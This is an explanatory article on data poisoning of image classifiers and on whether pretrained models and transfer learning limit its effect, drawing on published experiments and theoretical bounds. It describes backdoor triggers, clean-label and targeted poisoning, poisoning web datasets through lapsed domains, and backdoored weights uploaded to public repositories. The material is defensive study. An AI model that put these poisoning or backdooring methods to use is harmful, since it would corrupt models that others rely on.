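# Transfer learning as a defence against data poisoning, and where it fails

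## What is data poisoning, and how could a pretrained model reduce its effect?

Data poisoning means corrupting training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. Developers often gather training examples from sources they do not control, so anyone who can add or alter a few of them gains some influence over the finished model. Transfer learning takes a pretrained model, one already trained on another dataset, and adapts it to a new task. People mostly do this to save data and computing time, but it may also reduce the effect of poisoned examples in the new data, because a model that starts with useful abilities has less to learn from that data.

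Suppose a nature reserve wants to sort the photographs from its trail cameras into ten kinds of animal. The staff search the web for pictures of foxes, deer, dogs and so on, label each picture with the words that came with it, and train a small image classifier on them. An attacker has planted some of these pictures. Planting pictures can be cheap. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues explain in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), and the picture at an address can change after the list is published. An attacker who buys a lapsed domain can serve any picture to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards. Carlini and colleagues put the price of controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, a widely used collection of captioned images, at 60 dollars.

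They also knew of no real attack on a dataset of that size when they wrote. But there have been real attacks on systems that keep learning from what users send them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions campaigns in which senders flooded Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails to try to spoil its training.

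### What the planted pictures are for

Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower the accuracy of the reserve's classifier on test pictures in general. A crude way to do this would be to post many pictures of foxes with the caption "deer". Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning, since a classifier that fails everywhere is effectively unavailable. It is the easiest kind of poisoning to notice, because the staff only have to test the classifier on pictures they trust.

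Targeted poisoning is harder to detect. A poacher might want a model to label one particular photograph of his dog "fox" while sorting every other picture correctly. He would tamper only with the training pictures, leaving that photograph unchanged. An ordinary accuracy test would almost certainly miss the result, because it would be one wrong answer among hundreds of right ones.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Here the poacher plants training pictures of various animals wearing a yellow tag, all labelled "deer". If the classifier learns this connection, it will label any animal with a yellow tag as a deer and still classify untagged animals correctly. To use the backdoor, the poacher must also put a tag in front of the camera, so the attack needs some control over both the training pictures and the pictures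 classified later.

Clean-label poisoning refers to how an attack is hidden, and the attack can have any of the goals above. Each altered picture still has a label that looks correct. For example, a picture of a fox is still labelled "fox", but its pixels differ from the original by amounts too small to see. The obvious precaution of having a staff member check the collection for wrong labels therefore fails.

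With unlearnable examples, the photographers alter their own pictures to stop the reserve from using them to train a useful classifier. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed that people add faint noise to pictures before posting them, so that a classifier trained on those pictures does no better than guessing on normal ones. For a picture *x* with label *y*, their method looks for the small alteration δ that minimises the classifier's loss ℓ(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), a number measuring how wrong its answer is. Training changes a model in response to error, so the classifier learns almost nothing about foxes from a picture that produces almost no error. The noise can differ from picture to picture, or every fox picture can carry the same pattern, in which case the classifier can learn to recognise the pattern and ignore the animal. Huang and colleagues normally let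 each colour value change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

In the terms above, this is indiscriminate, clean-label poisoning, usually of a whole dataset at once. A pretrained model that overcomes it defeats someone's attempt to keep their pictures out of a training set, so whether it counts as a defence depends on whether one sides with that person or with whoever is training the model.

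Data poisoning differs from adversarial examples, although the two subjects share much of their mathematics. Poisoning acts during training and changes the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets). An adversarial example is an input altered after training so that the model gets it wrong, and it leaves the weights unchanged. A poacher who sticks a carefully computed pattern on his dog to fool a clean classifier is using an adversarial example, but the pattern is a backdoor if it works only because of pictures he planted in the training data. Evidence about whether pretrained models resist adversarial examples therefore does not settle whether they resist poisoning.

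### Which weights the new data can change

A typical image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, also called the encoder, turns a picture *x* into a list of numbers, its features. The head turns those features into a score for each animal. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2025) uses θ for the extractor's weights and φ for the head's, so the whole classifier is *h*(*x*) = *f*(*g*(*x*; θ); φ). Training adjusts weights to reduce the sum of the losses ℓ(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) over all the labelled pictures, including the planted ones. Training methods differ in the starting values of θ and in whether θ can change during training.

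Training from scratch starts with random values for both θ and φ. The classifier then learns everything from the reserve's own collection, even how to tell an edge from a patch of fur, so the planted pictures influence all of it.

A linear probe keeps a pretrained extractor frozen. The reserve's pictures, called the downstream data, can change only the head, φ, which is a linear classifier. If the extractor produces 512 features, the head for ten animals has 512 × 10 weights and ten offsets, or 5,130 adjustable numbers, while the extractor typically has millions. Planted pictures can shift the boundaries between animals, but they can't change which pictures have similar features.

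Full fine-tuning also starts from the pretrained θ but lets the downstream data change every weight, in the extractor as well as the head. In principle, this gives the same freedom as training from scratch, so any protection has to come from the starting point and from how far training moves the weights away from it. Compromises between the two main methods are common. Zhang and colleagues, for example, consider users whose machines can train only the last few layers. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) calls the two main methods linear transfer learning and end-to-end transfer learning.

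### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

A pretrained extractor may offer protection because it can already separate foxes from deer fairly well, so the reserve needs fewer pictures and the weights need not change much. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism specifically for unlearnable examples. A network with random weights has no learned features for either the shape of a fox or a faint artificial pattern, and the pattern is easier to link to the label. A pretrained network already has features for the fox, so it can link the label to the real content of the picture without relying on the planted pattern.

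This argument is plausible but has gaps. Small weight changes are only a tendency. A network trained from scratch that finds a shortcut early may have little error left to correct, and may hardly change after that. The argument also seems stronger for faint noise than for a yellow tag. An extractor trained on millions of varied photographs may well have features that respond to small yellow objects, and the head can then use those features to connect the tag with "deer", even if the extractor is frozen.

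Then there is the arithmetic. Say the attacker manages to plant 50 pictures.

| Training pictures | Poisoned | Share of all pictures | Share of one class, if all 50 are in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (5,000 per animal) | 50 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2,500 (250 per animal) | 50 | 2% | 20% |

The sizes are realistic. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a benchmark for poisoning attacks on image classifiers, pair 2,500 images with transfer learning and 50,000 with training from scratch, because a network that starts from random weights generalises poorly from so few images. The reserve that saves itself the trouble of collecting 47,500 pictures has made each planted picture count for twenty times as much. If ε is the poisoned share, the average loss that training reduces is

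(1 − ε) × (average loss on clean pictures) + ε × (average loss on poisoned pictures),

and ε has gone from 0.001 to 0.02. Whether better features make up for a twentyfold increase in the weight of the poison is something only experiments can decide, and the answer need not be the same for every kind of attack.

The twentyfold increase in the table applies if the attacker can plant only a fixed number of pictures, because each one takes effort. If the attacker instead controls a fixed share of what any search returns, a smaller collection contains fewer planted pictures and ε stays the same. At 0.1%, a collection of 2,500 would contain two or three. Schwarzschild and colleagues counted how many of the first 100 Google Images results came from the same source for each of ten search terms. The largest source for a term supplied between 5 and 14. Fifty pictures is therefore a generous allowance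 for an attacker who runs one website, but not for one who buys up lapsed domains.

The reserve could use a pretrained model and still collect 50,000 pictures, which would remove the problem of shares. Or it could collect 2,500 and inspect every one. At ten seconds each, that would take about seven hours, compared with nearly 140 for the larger set. Inspection would catch the mislabelled foxes and probably the yellow tags, but it would do little against clean-label poison.

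### Where poison can enter

So far, the poison has been in the downstream data. With transfer learning, it can also be in the pretraining data or the released weights. The pretraining data is the much larger collection from which the extractor learned its features, and it often comes from the open web by the route that Carlini and colleagues describe. The released weights are the file that the reserve downloads. A dishonest developer can build a fault into the model before publishing it, or a stranger can train a backdoor into a sound model and upload the result to a public repository such as Hugging Face. Vassilev and colleagues class direct tampering with weights as model poisoning rather than data poisoning, though the outcome for the reserve could look much the same.

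The defence therefore depends on the pretrained model being clean, in which case the reserve can rely partly on that model and less on untrusted pictures. If the model is compromised, freezing the extractor preserves the fault along with the useful features, and some backdoors can survive further training. A widely used model has many users who might notice a problem, which gives the reserve some reason to trust it. But the reserve has no easy way to check that the model is clean, and a backdoor does not show up in ordinary use.

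### How to tell whether an attack worked

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the classifier gets right. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output. For a backdoor, Zhang and colleagues define it over triggered pictures from every class except the attacker's chosen one, since the classifier should label a deer with a yellow tag "deer" anyway. Suppose the reserve has 1,000 test pictures, 100 of each animal. If the classifier gets 900 of them right, clean accuracy is 90%. If the staff add a yellow tag to the 900 pictures that do not show deer, and the classifier labels 810 of them "deer", the attack success rate is also 90%. A backdoor attacker wants high clean accuracy as well as a high attack success rate, because the staff would replace a classifier that visibly failed on ordinary pictures.

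A targeted attack on one photograph either works or does not, so researchers repeat the whole attack many times with different targets and report the share of trials that succeeded. For indiscriminate poisoning and unlearnable examples, they measure the damage as the fall in clean accuracy. A classifier built on a pretrained model can be more accurate after poisoning than one trained from scratch without being better protected. For example, if poisoning reduces the pretrained classifier's accuracy from 92% to 82% and the other's from 80% to 70%, both have lost ten points.

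Neither measure means much without the poison budget, the amount the attacker may change. The budget can be a number of examples, a share of the dataset or a limit on the size of each alteration, like the 8 steps in 255 above, and many attacks combine these. Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that a percentage alone is a poor basis for comparing attacks.

Reported success rates also depend on what the attacker knew. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about it. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the type of network but not its weights. An attacker without the real model can train substitutes, design poison against them and hope it also works on the real one, as Aghakhani and colleagues do.

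An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. (Zhang and colleagues use the word differently, for someone who plants the same trigger in both the extractor and the downstream data.) When the defence is a pretrained model, an adaptive attacker knows which model the reserve will use, how the staff will adapt it, or both. An attacker could plausibly know this, because popular pretrained extractors are public downloads. If the staff freeze one, a poacher with the same file can work out beforehand exactly which features every planted picture will produce. The poacher could not do this for a network that the staff have yet to train from random numbers, because nobody outside the reserve can know its weights. Success against an attacker who ignored the extractor is therefore weak evidence that the defence will work against one who used the extractor to design the pictures.

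## Does pretraining help when labels are wrong at random?

The main experiment on this question came from a dispute about whether pretraining does more than save time. In 2018, developers of vision systems usually started from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) compared object detectors trained on the 118,000 pictures of the COCO dataset, some starting from ImageNet weights and others from random weights. After 180,000 training steps, the pretrained detector had an average precision (the standard score for the task) of 40.3, against 36.8 for the one trained from scratch. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3 respectively.

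Training from scratch also caught up with pretraining when He and colleagues used only a tenth of the pictures. They concluded that pretraining speeds up learning but does not necessarily improve final accuracy or prevent overfitting, where a network fits the training pictures at the expense of new ones. They also warned that short training schedules make comparisons unfair to networks that start from random weights.

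Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, accepted that a network without pretraining can catch up with a pretrained one by training for longer on correctly labelled data. But they argued that if many labels are wrong, a network that trains for long enough memorises the errors and gets worse.

### The 2019 experiment

Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a network on Downsampled ImageNet, the same photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. They then fine-tuned all its weights on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 50,000 small training pictures with 10 and 100 classes. Beforehand, they corrupted the training labels at random. For *K* classes and a corruption strength *s*, they used the matrix

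*C* = (1 − *s*)*I* + *s***11**ᵀ/*K*,

where *I* is the identity matrix and **11**ᵀ is a matrix of ones. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a picture of class *i* gets label *j*. In other words, each label survives with probability 1 − *s*, and otherwise a random draw from all *K* classes replaces it.

The draw can return the true class, although the paper's text describes the new label as always incorrect. With ten classes and *s* = 0.6, 46% of labels are therefore correct (0.4 + 0.6/10), and each of the nine wrong labels gets 6%. More than half the foxes would have the wrong label, but they would still be labelled "fox" almost eight times as often as "deer".

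They repeated the training at eleven strengths from 0 to 1, plotted test error against strength and measured the area under the curve, which is roughly the average error over the range. At *s* = 1 the labels contain no information, so without trusted labels any method should get about 90% of CIFAR-10 wrong. That point adds about 4.5 to the area.

| Area under the error curve (%) | No correction | Forward Correction | Gold Loss Correction, 5% trusted | Gold Loss Correction, 10% trusted |
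|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 28.7 | 25.5 | 14.0 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 15.9 | 15.7 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100, from scratch | 55.4 | 52.6 | 46.8 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 39.1 | 42.8 | 33.7 | 28.4 |

Pretraining alone cut the area by 45% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on CIFAR-100. The last three columns add methods designed for wrong labels. Gold Loss Correction uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate the matrix *C*, then corrects for it during training. A pretrained network with 5% trusted labels did better than a network trained from scratch with 10%, so pretraining helped more than checking another 2,500 pictures by hand.

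Forward Correction estimates *C* from the corrupted data, without trusted labels. It helped the networks trained from scratch, made almost no difference to the pretrained one on CIFAR-10, and made the pretrained one on CIFAR-100 worse, raising the area from 39.1 to 42.8. The correction may not have caused the worse result, because the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) also changed. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned with a rate of 0.001 without correction and 0.01 with it, because the estimated matrix made training more erratic.

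The pretrained network did well on CIFAR-10 even without having seen correctly labelled examples of its classes, such as dogs and trucks. With 153 related classes removed from ImageNet before pretraining, the area was slightly lower, at 14.5. The choice of pretraining data still matters. Pretraining on Places365, a collection of scenes, gave 19.3 on CIFAR-10 but 49.5 on CIFAR-100, where most of the benefit disappeared.

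### Why stopping early could help

The proposed explanation is that a network tends to learn the general pattern before it memorises wrong labels. At first, the many pictures of foxes labelled "fox" push the weights in a similar direction, while those with random wrong labels push them in different directions and partly cancel out. Once the network has learned the general pattern, most of the remaining error comes from the wrong labels, and further training memorises those one by one. A pretrained network needs only a few passes through the data to learn the general pattern, so its developers can stop training before much memorisation happens.

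Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, observed this order in BERT, a pretrained language model. They trained it to pick out names of people and places from text with some wrong labels. Its accuracy rose quickly, stayed level for several epochs (passes through the training data), and fell only when it began to memorise the errors. With 30% of the labels corrupted, stopping during the level period lowered validation performance by just 0.9%. The same architecture with random weights had no level period, which is good evidence that the starting weights mattered. But when they fine-tuned a pretrained image network on CIFAR-10, it began memorising wrong labels immediately. For images, the staff of the nature reserve may have to choose the stopping point more carefully.

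Whether models learn the right answers before the wrong labels also depends on the task. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on false sums such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 first gave the right answer, 5485, and only later memorised the wrong one. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports almost the opposite for other arithmetic tasks. Models memorised the wrong labels faster than the right ones, and their accuracy on new problems improved substantially only after they had fitted the whole training set. Stopping those models early would have left the memorised errors in place and prevented most of the improvement on new problems.

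Errors made by people may be a bigger problem than random ones. *NoiseBench* (2024) compared real and simulated labelling errors on the same kind of task that Tänzer and colleagues used. With simulated errors, models at first fitted the correct labels better than the corrupted ones, but with real errors they fitted the wrong labels from the start. This is probably because people make similar mistakes on similar examples, which gives the model a pattern to learn.

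### The weights or the schedule?

The 2019 experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from the pretrained weights. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the pretrained networks for 10 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.001 in the uncorrected runs. They trained the others from scratch for 100 epochs at 0.1, with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If networks memorise wrong labels late in training, the ones trained from scratch had ten times as many passes through the data in which to do so. The experiment fairly compares two ordinary training methods, but it doesn't include a network that starts from random weights and stops training at its best point.

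Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, came closer to separating the two. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 for 10 epochs, starting from random weights, ImageNet weights, or weights from SimCLR. SimCLR learns without labels, by giving similar features to two altered copies of the same picture, and here it learned from the CIFAR-10 training pictures. In this experiment the replacement label was always wrong, so the first column below is the true share of wrong labels.

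| Wrong labels | Random weights | ImageNet weights | SimCLR weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

With 60% wrong labels, the network trained from random weights lost 23.8 points of accuracy relative to clean labels. The loss was 15.4 points with ImageNet weights and 11.1 with SimCLR weights, so pretraining helped when the training schedule was the same. At 80%, the networks with ImageNet and random starting weights both lost about 56 points. Szczecina and colleagues write that ImageNet pretraining offers little or no advantage as label noise increases. Their figures support this at 80% but not at 60%, where the ImageNet network was still 14.5 points ahead of the one trained from random weights.

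Training both networks for 10 epochs brings back the objection from He and colleagues, because 10 epochs is very short for a network that starts from random weights. Szczecina and colleagues therefore also trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 with 60% wrong labels. The network that started from random weights took longer to reach its best accuracy and then deteriorated quickly. The one that started from SimCLR weights reached a higher peak and deteriorated more slowly. This is the best evidence here that pretrained weights can slow memorisation rather than just let training finish sooner, but it does not cover a downloaded ImageNet model. Learning from the untrusted pictures without their labels avoids the harm from false labels, but it would still expose the extractor to any pictures that an attacker had altered.

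A study of data in tables suggests the opposite. In *SCARF*, Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) pretrained small networks on 69 datasets whose examples are rows of numbers and categories. Their method replaces 60% of the entries in a row with values from the same columns of other rows, and trains the network to match the altered row to the original. They then replaced 30% of the training labels with labels drawn at random. The draw could again return the true label, so only about 15% of labels were wrong in a dataset with two classes.

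With randomly wrong labels, pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 2.26% relative to the network without it, compared with 2.35% with clean labels. So pretraining made the networks more accurate but, on this measure, gave no extra protection against wrong labels. The averages leave out datasets on which the two networks performed about the same, so the small difference between the averages means little. Bahri and colleagues stopped training every network, pretrained or not, when its error on correctly labelled validation data stopped improving. Stopping at a good time may therefore explain much of the extra advantage that pretraining has shown elsewhere under label noise, though small networks trained on tables differ greatly from image classifiers.

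### Errors that resemble human mistakes

The reserve's volunteers would confuse a distant fox with a dog far more often than with a heron. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (Gu, Masotto and colleagues, 2021) simulates errors of this kind by training a varied group of imperfect classifiers on half of a dataset with clean labels and letting them label the other half. Hard pictures then get wrong labels more often than easy ones. The simulated errors were slightly closer than random errors to those in real human labels for CIFAR-10. At the middle noise level, the distance was 0.301 for the simulated errors and 0.335 for random ones, where 0 means identical.

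They trained three types of network on the simulated labels, starting each type from both random weights and ImageNet weights. On CIFAR-10 and on Cats vs Dogs, a set of pet photographs, the pretrained networks were more accurate, and their accuracy fell more slowly as label errors increased. On PatchCamelyon, which consists of microscope images of lymph node tissue, pretraining did not improve accuracy under noisy labels. Gu and colleagues suggest that features learned from ImageNet are of little use for images so unlike photographs. This limit would matter more to a hospital than to the reserve, whose pictures are much closer to ImageNet's.

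Szczecina and colleagues tested pretraining against real human errors, using versions of the CIFAR datasets relabelled by annotators. With about 40% of labels wrong, SimCLR pretraining raised accuracy from 72.7% to 78.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.9% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100. These gains of 6.0 and 3.7 points are only slightly larger than the gains with clean labels (5.4 and 3.2) and well below those with 40% random errors (9.8 and 9.0). The runs with human errors used 50 epochs of pretraining instead of 100, but 50 epochs were enough for most of the benefit. Results with random errors therefore probably overstate how much pretraining protects against human mistakes.

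### A frozen extractor can still fit wrong labels

When the extractor is frozen, only the small linear head can memorise the training labels, but this can still greatly reduce accuracy, as Wang and Zhang (2026) show in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*. They trained linear probes on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using features from frozen ImageNet networks. With 40% wrong labels and the default settings, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 64.0% for a network with 512 features, and from 88.8% to 49.0% for one with 1,280. Even the smaller head had 5,130 parameters, more than one for each training picture.

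Nearly all the useful information was in a small part of the feature space, and the probe had been using the rest mainly to fit wrong labels. When Wang and Zhang reduced the 1,280 features to about 60 combinations that captured the most variation, accuracy at 40% noise rose from 49.0% to 85.0%. A simpler remedy, keeping all the features but increasing the penalty on large weights, did slightly better at 85.9%. They chose the strength of the penalty using 1,000 correctly labelled pictures. The frozen extractor was still useful, but the probe had to be constrained, and needed some trusted data, to benefit from it.

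Other frozen models held up better without this tuning. Szczecina and colleagues used DINOv2, a large vision model from Meta, to classify satellite images over 10 epochs. As wrong labels rose from none to 40%, a linear probe lost 1.9 points of accuracy, full fine-tuning lost 3.8, and a similar network trained from scratch lost 6.8. At 40%, full fine-tuning was still slightly more accurate than the probe, at 92.9% against 92.6%. *LiLAW* (2025), which presents a method for weighting training examples by difficulty, reports that linear probes lost about four points on a version of CIFAR-100 over the same range. Wang and Zhang trained on few pictures and let their solver run for up to 1,000 iterations, which may explain why their probes fitted so many errors. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) notes that almost no work has studied label noise with frozen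 features and a small head, even though this is becoming the default way to use such models.

A more extreme precaution is to ignore the downstream labels altogether. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, can classify a picture from the names of the classes alone, so errors in the reserve's labels could not affect it. But *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that CLIP was less accurate when used this way than when adapted on noisy labels with noise-tolerant methods, so unreliable labels can still be worth learning from.

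### From accidents to attacks

None of these experiments included an attacker who chose which examples to corrupt. A network can withstand many random errors because they are spread across many labels. In the example with *s* = 0.6, 54% of the labels are wrong, but any particular wrong label appears on only 6% of the foxes. The poacher from the previous section can make all his planted pictures push the classifier in the same direction. A yellow tag that always appears with the label "deer" is a consistent pattern, so a network might learn it early, before any sensible point to stop training. If he uses clean-label poisoning, all the labels are correct, so resistance to wrong labels doesn't help.

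## Why can better features make poisoning harder, and can the protection be proved?

The most damage a poacher can do to a linear probe by planting pictures depends on how far those pictures can push the boundary between two kinds of animal, and on how many genuine pictures the boundary would cross as it moved. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this for linear classifiers with two classes in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They assume an attacker who knows the clean data and the training method, and who can add examples but not remove or alter existing ones.

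Researchers ran four leading attacks on several datasets, adding three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. The attacks usually did similar damage to the same dataset, but the damage varied widely between datasets. The best attack raised the error rate from 0.3% to 3.0% on MNIST 6–9, where the task is to tell handwritten sixes from nines, and from 2.9% to 34.8% on Enron, where the task is to tell spam from legitimate email.

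### Separation, spread and room

Suppose the extractor described each picture with a single number, low for most foxes and high for most deer. The classifier would then be a threshold between the low and high values. For a simplified classifier and two bell-shaped classes of equal size and spread, Suya and colleagues prove that an attacker can do the most damage with only two kinds of example, the lowest permitted value labelled "deer" and the highest permitted value labelled "fox". These examples move the threshold towards one of the classes. If they are extreme enough, they can make the classifier label low values "deer" and high values "fox".

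When the classes are far apart and each has a narrow spread, the threshold can move some way before it misclassifies many real animals. A wide permitted range helps the attacker, because an example far on the wrong side adds more to the loss that training tries to reduce.

With many features, a linear classifier gives each input *x* a score *w*·*x* + *b*, where *w* holds the weights and *b* is an offset. The sign of the score decides the class. Suya and colleagues measure three properties of these scores. Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, and spread is the standard deviation of the scores within each class. Size is the distance between the highest and lowest scores that a permitted poisoned example can have, which measures how much freedom the attacker has. These are their results for a linear support vector machine, a common linear classifier.

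| Task | Error before poisoning | Increase at 3% poison (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (dogs and fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

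Low error on clean data is a poor sign of safety against poisoning. For the last row, Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of emails closest to the boundary, and the resulting classifier was almost perfect until it was attacked. The classifier for Adult was wrong about a fifth of the time on clean data, but the attacks barely increased its error.

They also gave the attacker more room while keeping the clean data the same. In the task of telling ones from sevens, they let poisoned pixels go up to three times the normal maximum, and poisoning then raised the error by 4.4 points instead of 2.2. Real image files don't allow such pixel values, but since the clean data hadn't changed, the extra room must have caused the extra damage.

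Restricting which examples the attacker could use helped less on Enron. Filtering out extreme examples raised the ratio of separation to size from 0.01 to 0.11, but an attack could still raise the error rate from 3.2% to 28.8%. The ratio of separation to spread stayed at 1.18, and an attacker apparently doesn't need extreme examples when the classes overlap this much.

### A limit on the damage

These figures come from known attacks, and a better attack might do more harm. Suya and colleagues therefore also prove a limit that holds for every attack within the budget:

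Risk(h_p) ≤ L(h_c) + ε · ℓ_M(Size)

Here h_p is the classifier that results from the best possible attack, and Risk(h_p) is the share of new, clean inputs that it gets wrong. h_c is the classifier that training would produce without poison, and L(h_c) is its average loss on clean data. ε is the number of poisoned examples per clean example, and Size is how much room the attacker has, measured with the weights of h_c.

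The function ℓ_M converts the distance *t* by which a score falls on the wrong side of the boundary into a loss. For the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, ℓ_M(*t*) = max(0, 1 + *t*). An input 4 units on the wrong side has a loss of 5, and an input at least 1 unit on the right side has no loss.

The proof begins with the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for any misclassified input, so the error rate can't exceed the average loss. Training chooses the classifier with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data, so its total can't exceed that of h_c. And if the boundary of h_c runs through the permitted range, no poisoned example can be more than Size away from it on the wrong side.

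Suppose the reserve's current features give L(h_c) = 0.05 and Size = 4, and the attacker adds 3% poison. The limit is then 0.05 + 0.03 × (1 + 4) = 0.20, so no attack can push the error rate above 20%. If a better extractor gives L(h_c) = 0.02 and Size = 2, the limit falls to 0.02 + 0.03 × (1 + 2) = 0.11. Better features can therefore reduce both the loss on clean pictures and the amount the poison adds to the limit. The reserve can't get the same benefit by simply shrinking the weights, because although this would reduce Size, it would also bring the clean pictures closer to the boundary and raise their loss.

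The limit can be very loose. If the average scores of the two classes are 2 apart, the ratios in the table imply a Size of about 8 for MNIST 6–9, and poison could raise the limit by as much as 0.28, about ten times what the best attack achieved. For Enron, Size would be about 200 and the limit would be above 6, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that their ratios can't predict how much damage the best attack would do.

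### Trucks, ships and better extractors

Suya and colleagues tested whether a better extractor improves these ratios. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 and saved copies after different numbers of epochs. They also trained LeNet, a much smaller network. They then froze each network and used its features to train linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships.

The attacker could give a poisoned example any features within the range of the clean examples. The reserve could enforce a similar limit by rejecting any picture with a feature outside the range found in a few trusted pictures. So the test combined a pretrained extractor with a simple filter.

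As the extractors improved, both ratios rose and the attacks did less damage. The correlation between each ratio and the increase in error was −0.98, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. However, the extractors had learned from CIFAR-10 itself, including the trucks and ships that the linear classifiers later had to separate. Few people who download a pretrained model can expect it to match their task so closely.

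Suya and colleagues therefore repeated the test with both classes removed from the extractors' training data. Better extractors again reduced the damage, though the correlations weakened to −0.66 for separation relative to spread and −0.90 for separation relative to size. These extractors had still learned from eight other classes in the same collection. Suya and colleagues call the original test, which involved only a handful of networks and one pair of classes, preliminary. It also compared good extractors with worse ones, so the reserve can't use it to judge whether a linear probe is safer than a network trained from scratch.

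Other figures in their paper give some reason for doubt. With 3% poison on all ten MNIST digits, known attacks added 1.1 points to the error of a small neural network, 8.0 points to that of a support vector machine and 22.9 points to that of logistic regression, another linear method. Neural networks may be harder to poison, or it may only be harder to work out the best poison for them. Either way, freezing the extractor leaves the reserve with a linear classifier, the type of model for which researchers have the best attacks, so the features have to be good enough to make up for that.

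### How much poison can a dataset tolerate?

A more general argument starts from the number of examples a task requires, and comes from Wang, Levine and Feizi's *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022). They consider an attacker who knows the clean data's distribution and can both insert and remove examples. Suppose even the most efficient learning method needs *n* clean examples before it is likely to classify a particular input correctly. They conjecture that no defence with *N* training examples can then tolerate more than about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. Beyond that, the attacker can make the answer no more likely to be right than a random guess.

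Intuitively, a basic understanding of the task requires at least *n* examples. If the attacker has poisoned one example in every *n*, a random sample of that size will usually contain some poison, so a learner can't rely on getting a clean one. The conjecture leaves out a constant factor, so the figures below are useful only for comparing rows.

| Training examples (*N*) | Examples needed (*n*) | Tolerable poison (*N*/*n*) | Share of the dataset |
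|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 500 | 100 | 0.2% |
| 50,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 2% |

If the reserve keeps all 50,000 pictures and finds a way to learn from a tenth as many, it can tolerate ten times as many poisoned pictures. If it instead collects only 2,500 pictures because the better method needs fewer, it can tolerate half as many poisoned pictures as it did at the start, though they make up ten times as large a share of the collection. As in the first section, whether the smaller collection is safer depends on whether the attacker can plant a fixed share of the pictures or a fixed number.

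Wang and colleagues prove the relationship in three artificial cases. In one, labels for different inputs have nothing in common, so a model can only memorise them. In another, each class is a bell-shaped cluster of points. The third is the most relevant to transfer learning, because it assumes a perfect pretrained extractor that already groups the pictures by animal. The classifier only has to learn each group's name. With *k* classes this takes on the order of *k* examples, and an attacker can defeat any defence by poisoning a share of the training data on the order of 1/*k*. Even with perfect features, a classifier for ten animals would therefore be exposed to an attacker who controls about a tenth of the training pictures.

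Wang and colleagues tested the effect of more efficient learning using data augmentation, which trains a network on varied copies of each picture. On CIFAR-10, networks with augmentation needed about half as much data to reach the same accuracy, and the number of poisoned examples that the defence could provably tolerate roughly doubled. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, the networks needed between a quarter and a third as much data, and the number more than tripled. It is reasonable to infer that pretraining protects against poison by lowering *n*, since people use pretrained models to learn from fewer examples, but these experiments did not test pretraining.

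They also tried hand-designed image features. A simple method that compared pictures using these features made the same defence about as robust as the best alternative when low accuracy was acceptable. This is the closest of their experiments to transfer learning because hand-designed features, like a frozen extractor, don't depend on the poisoned data.

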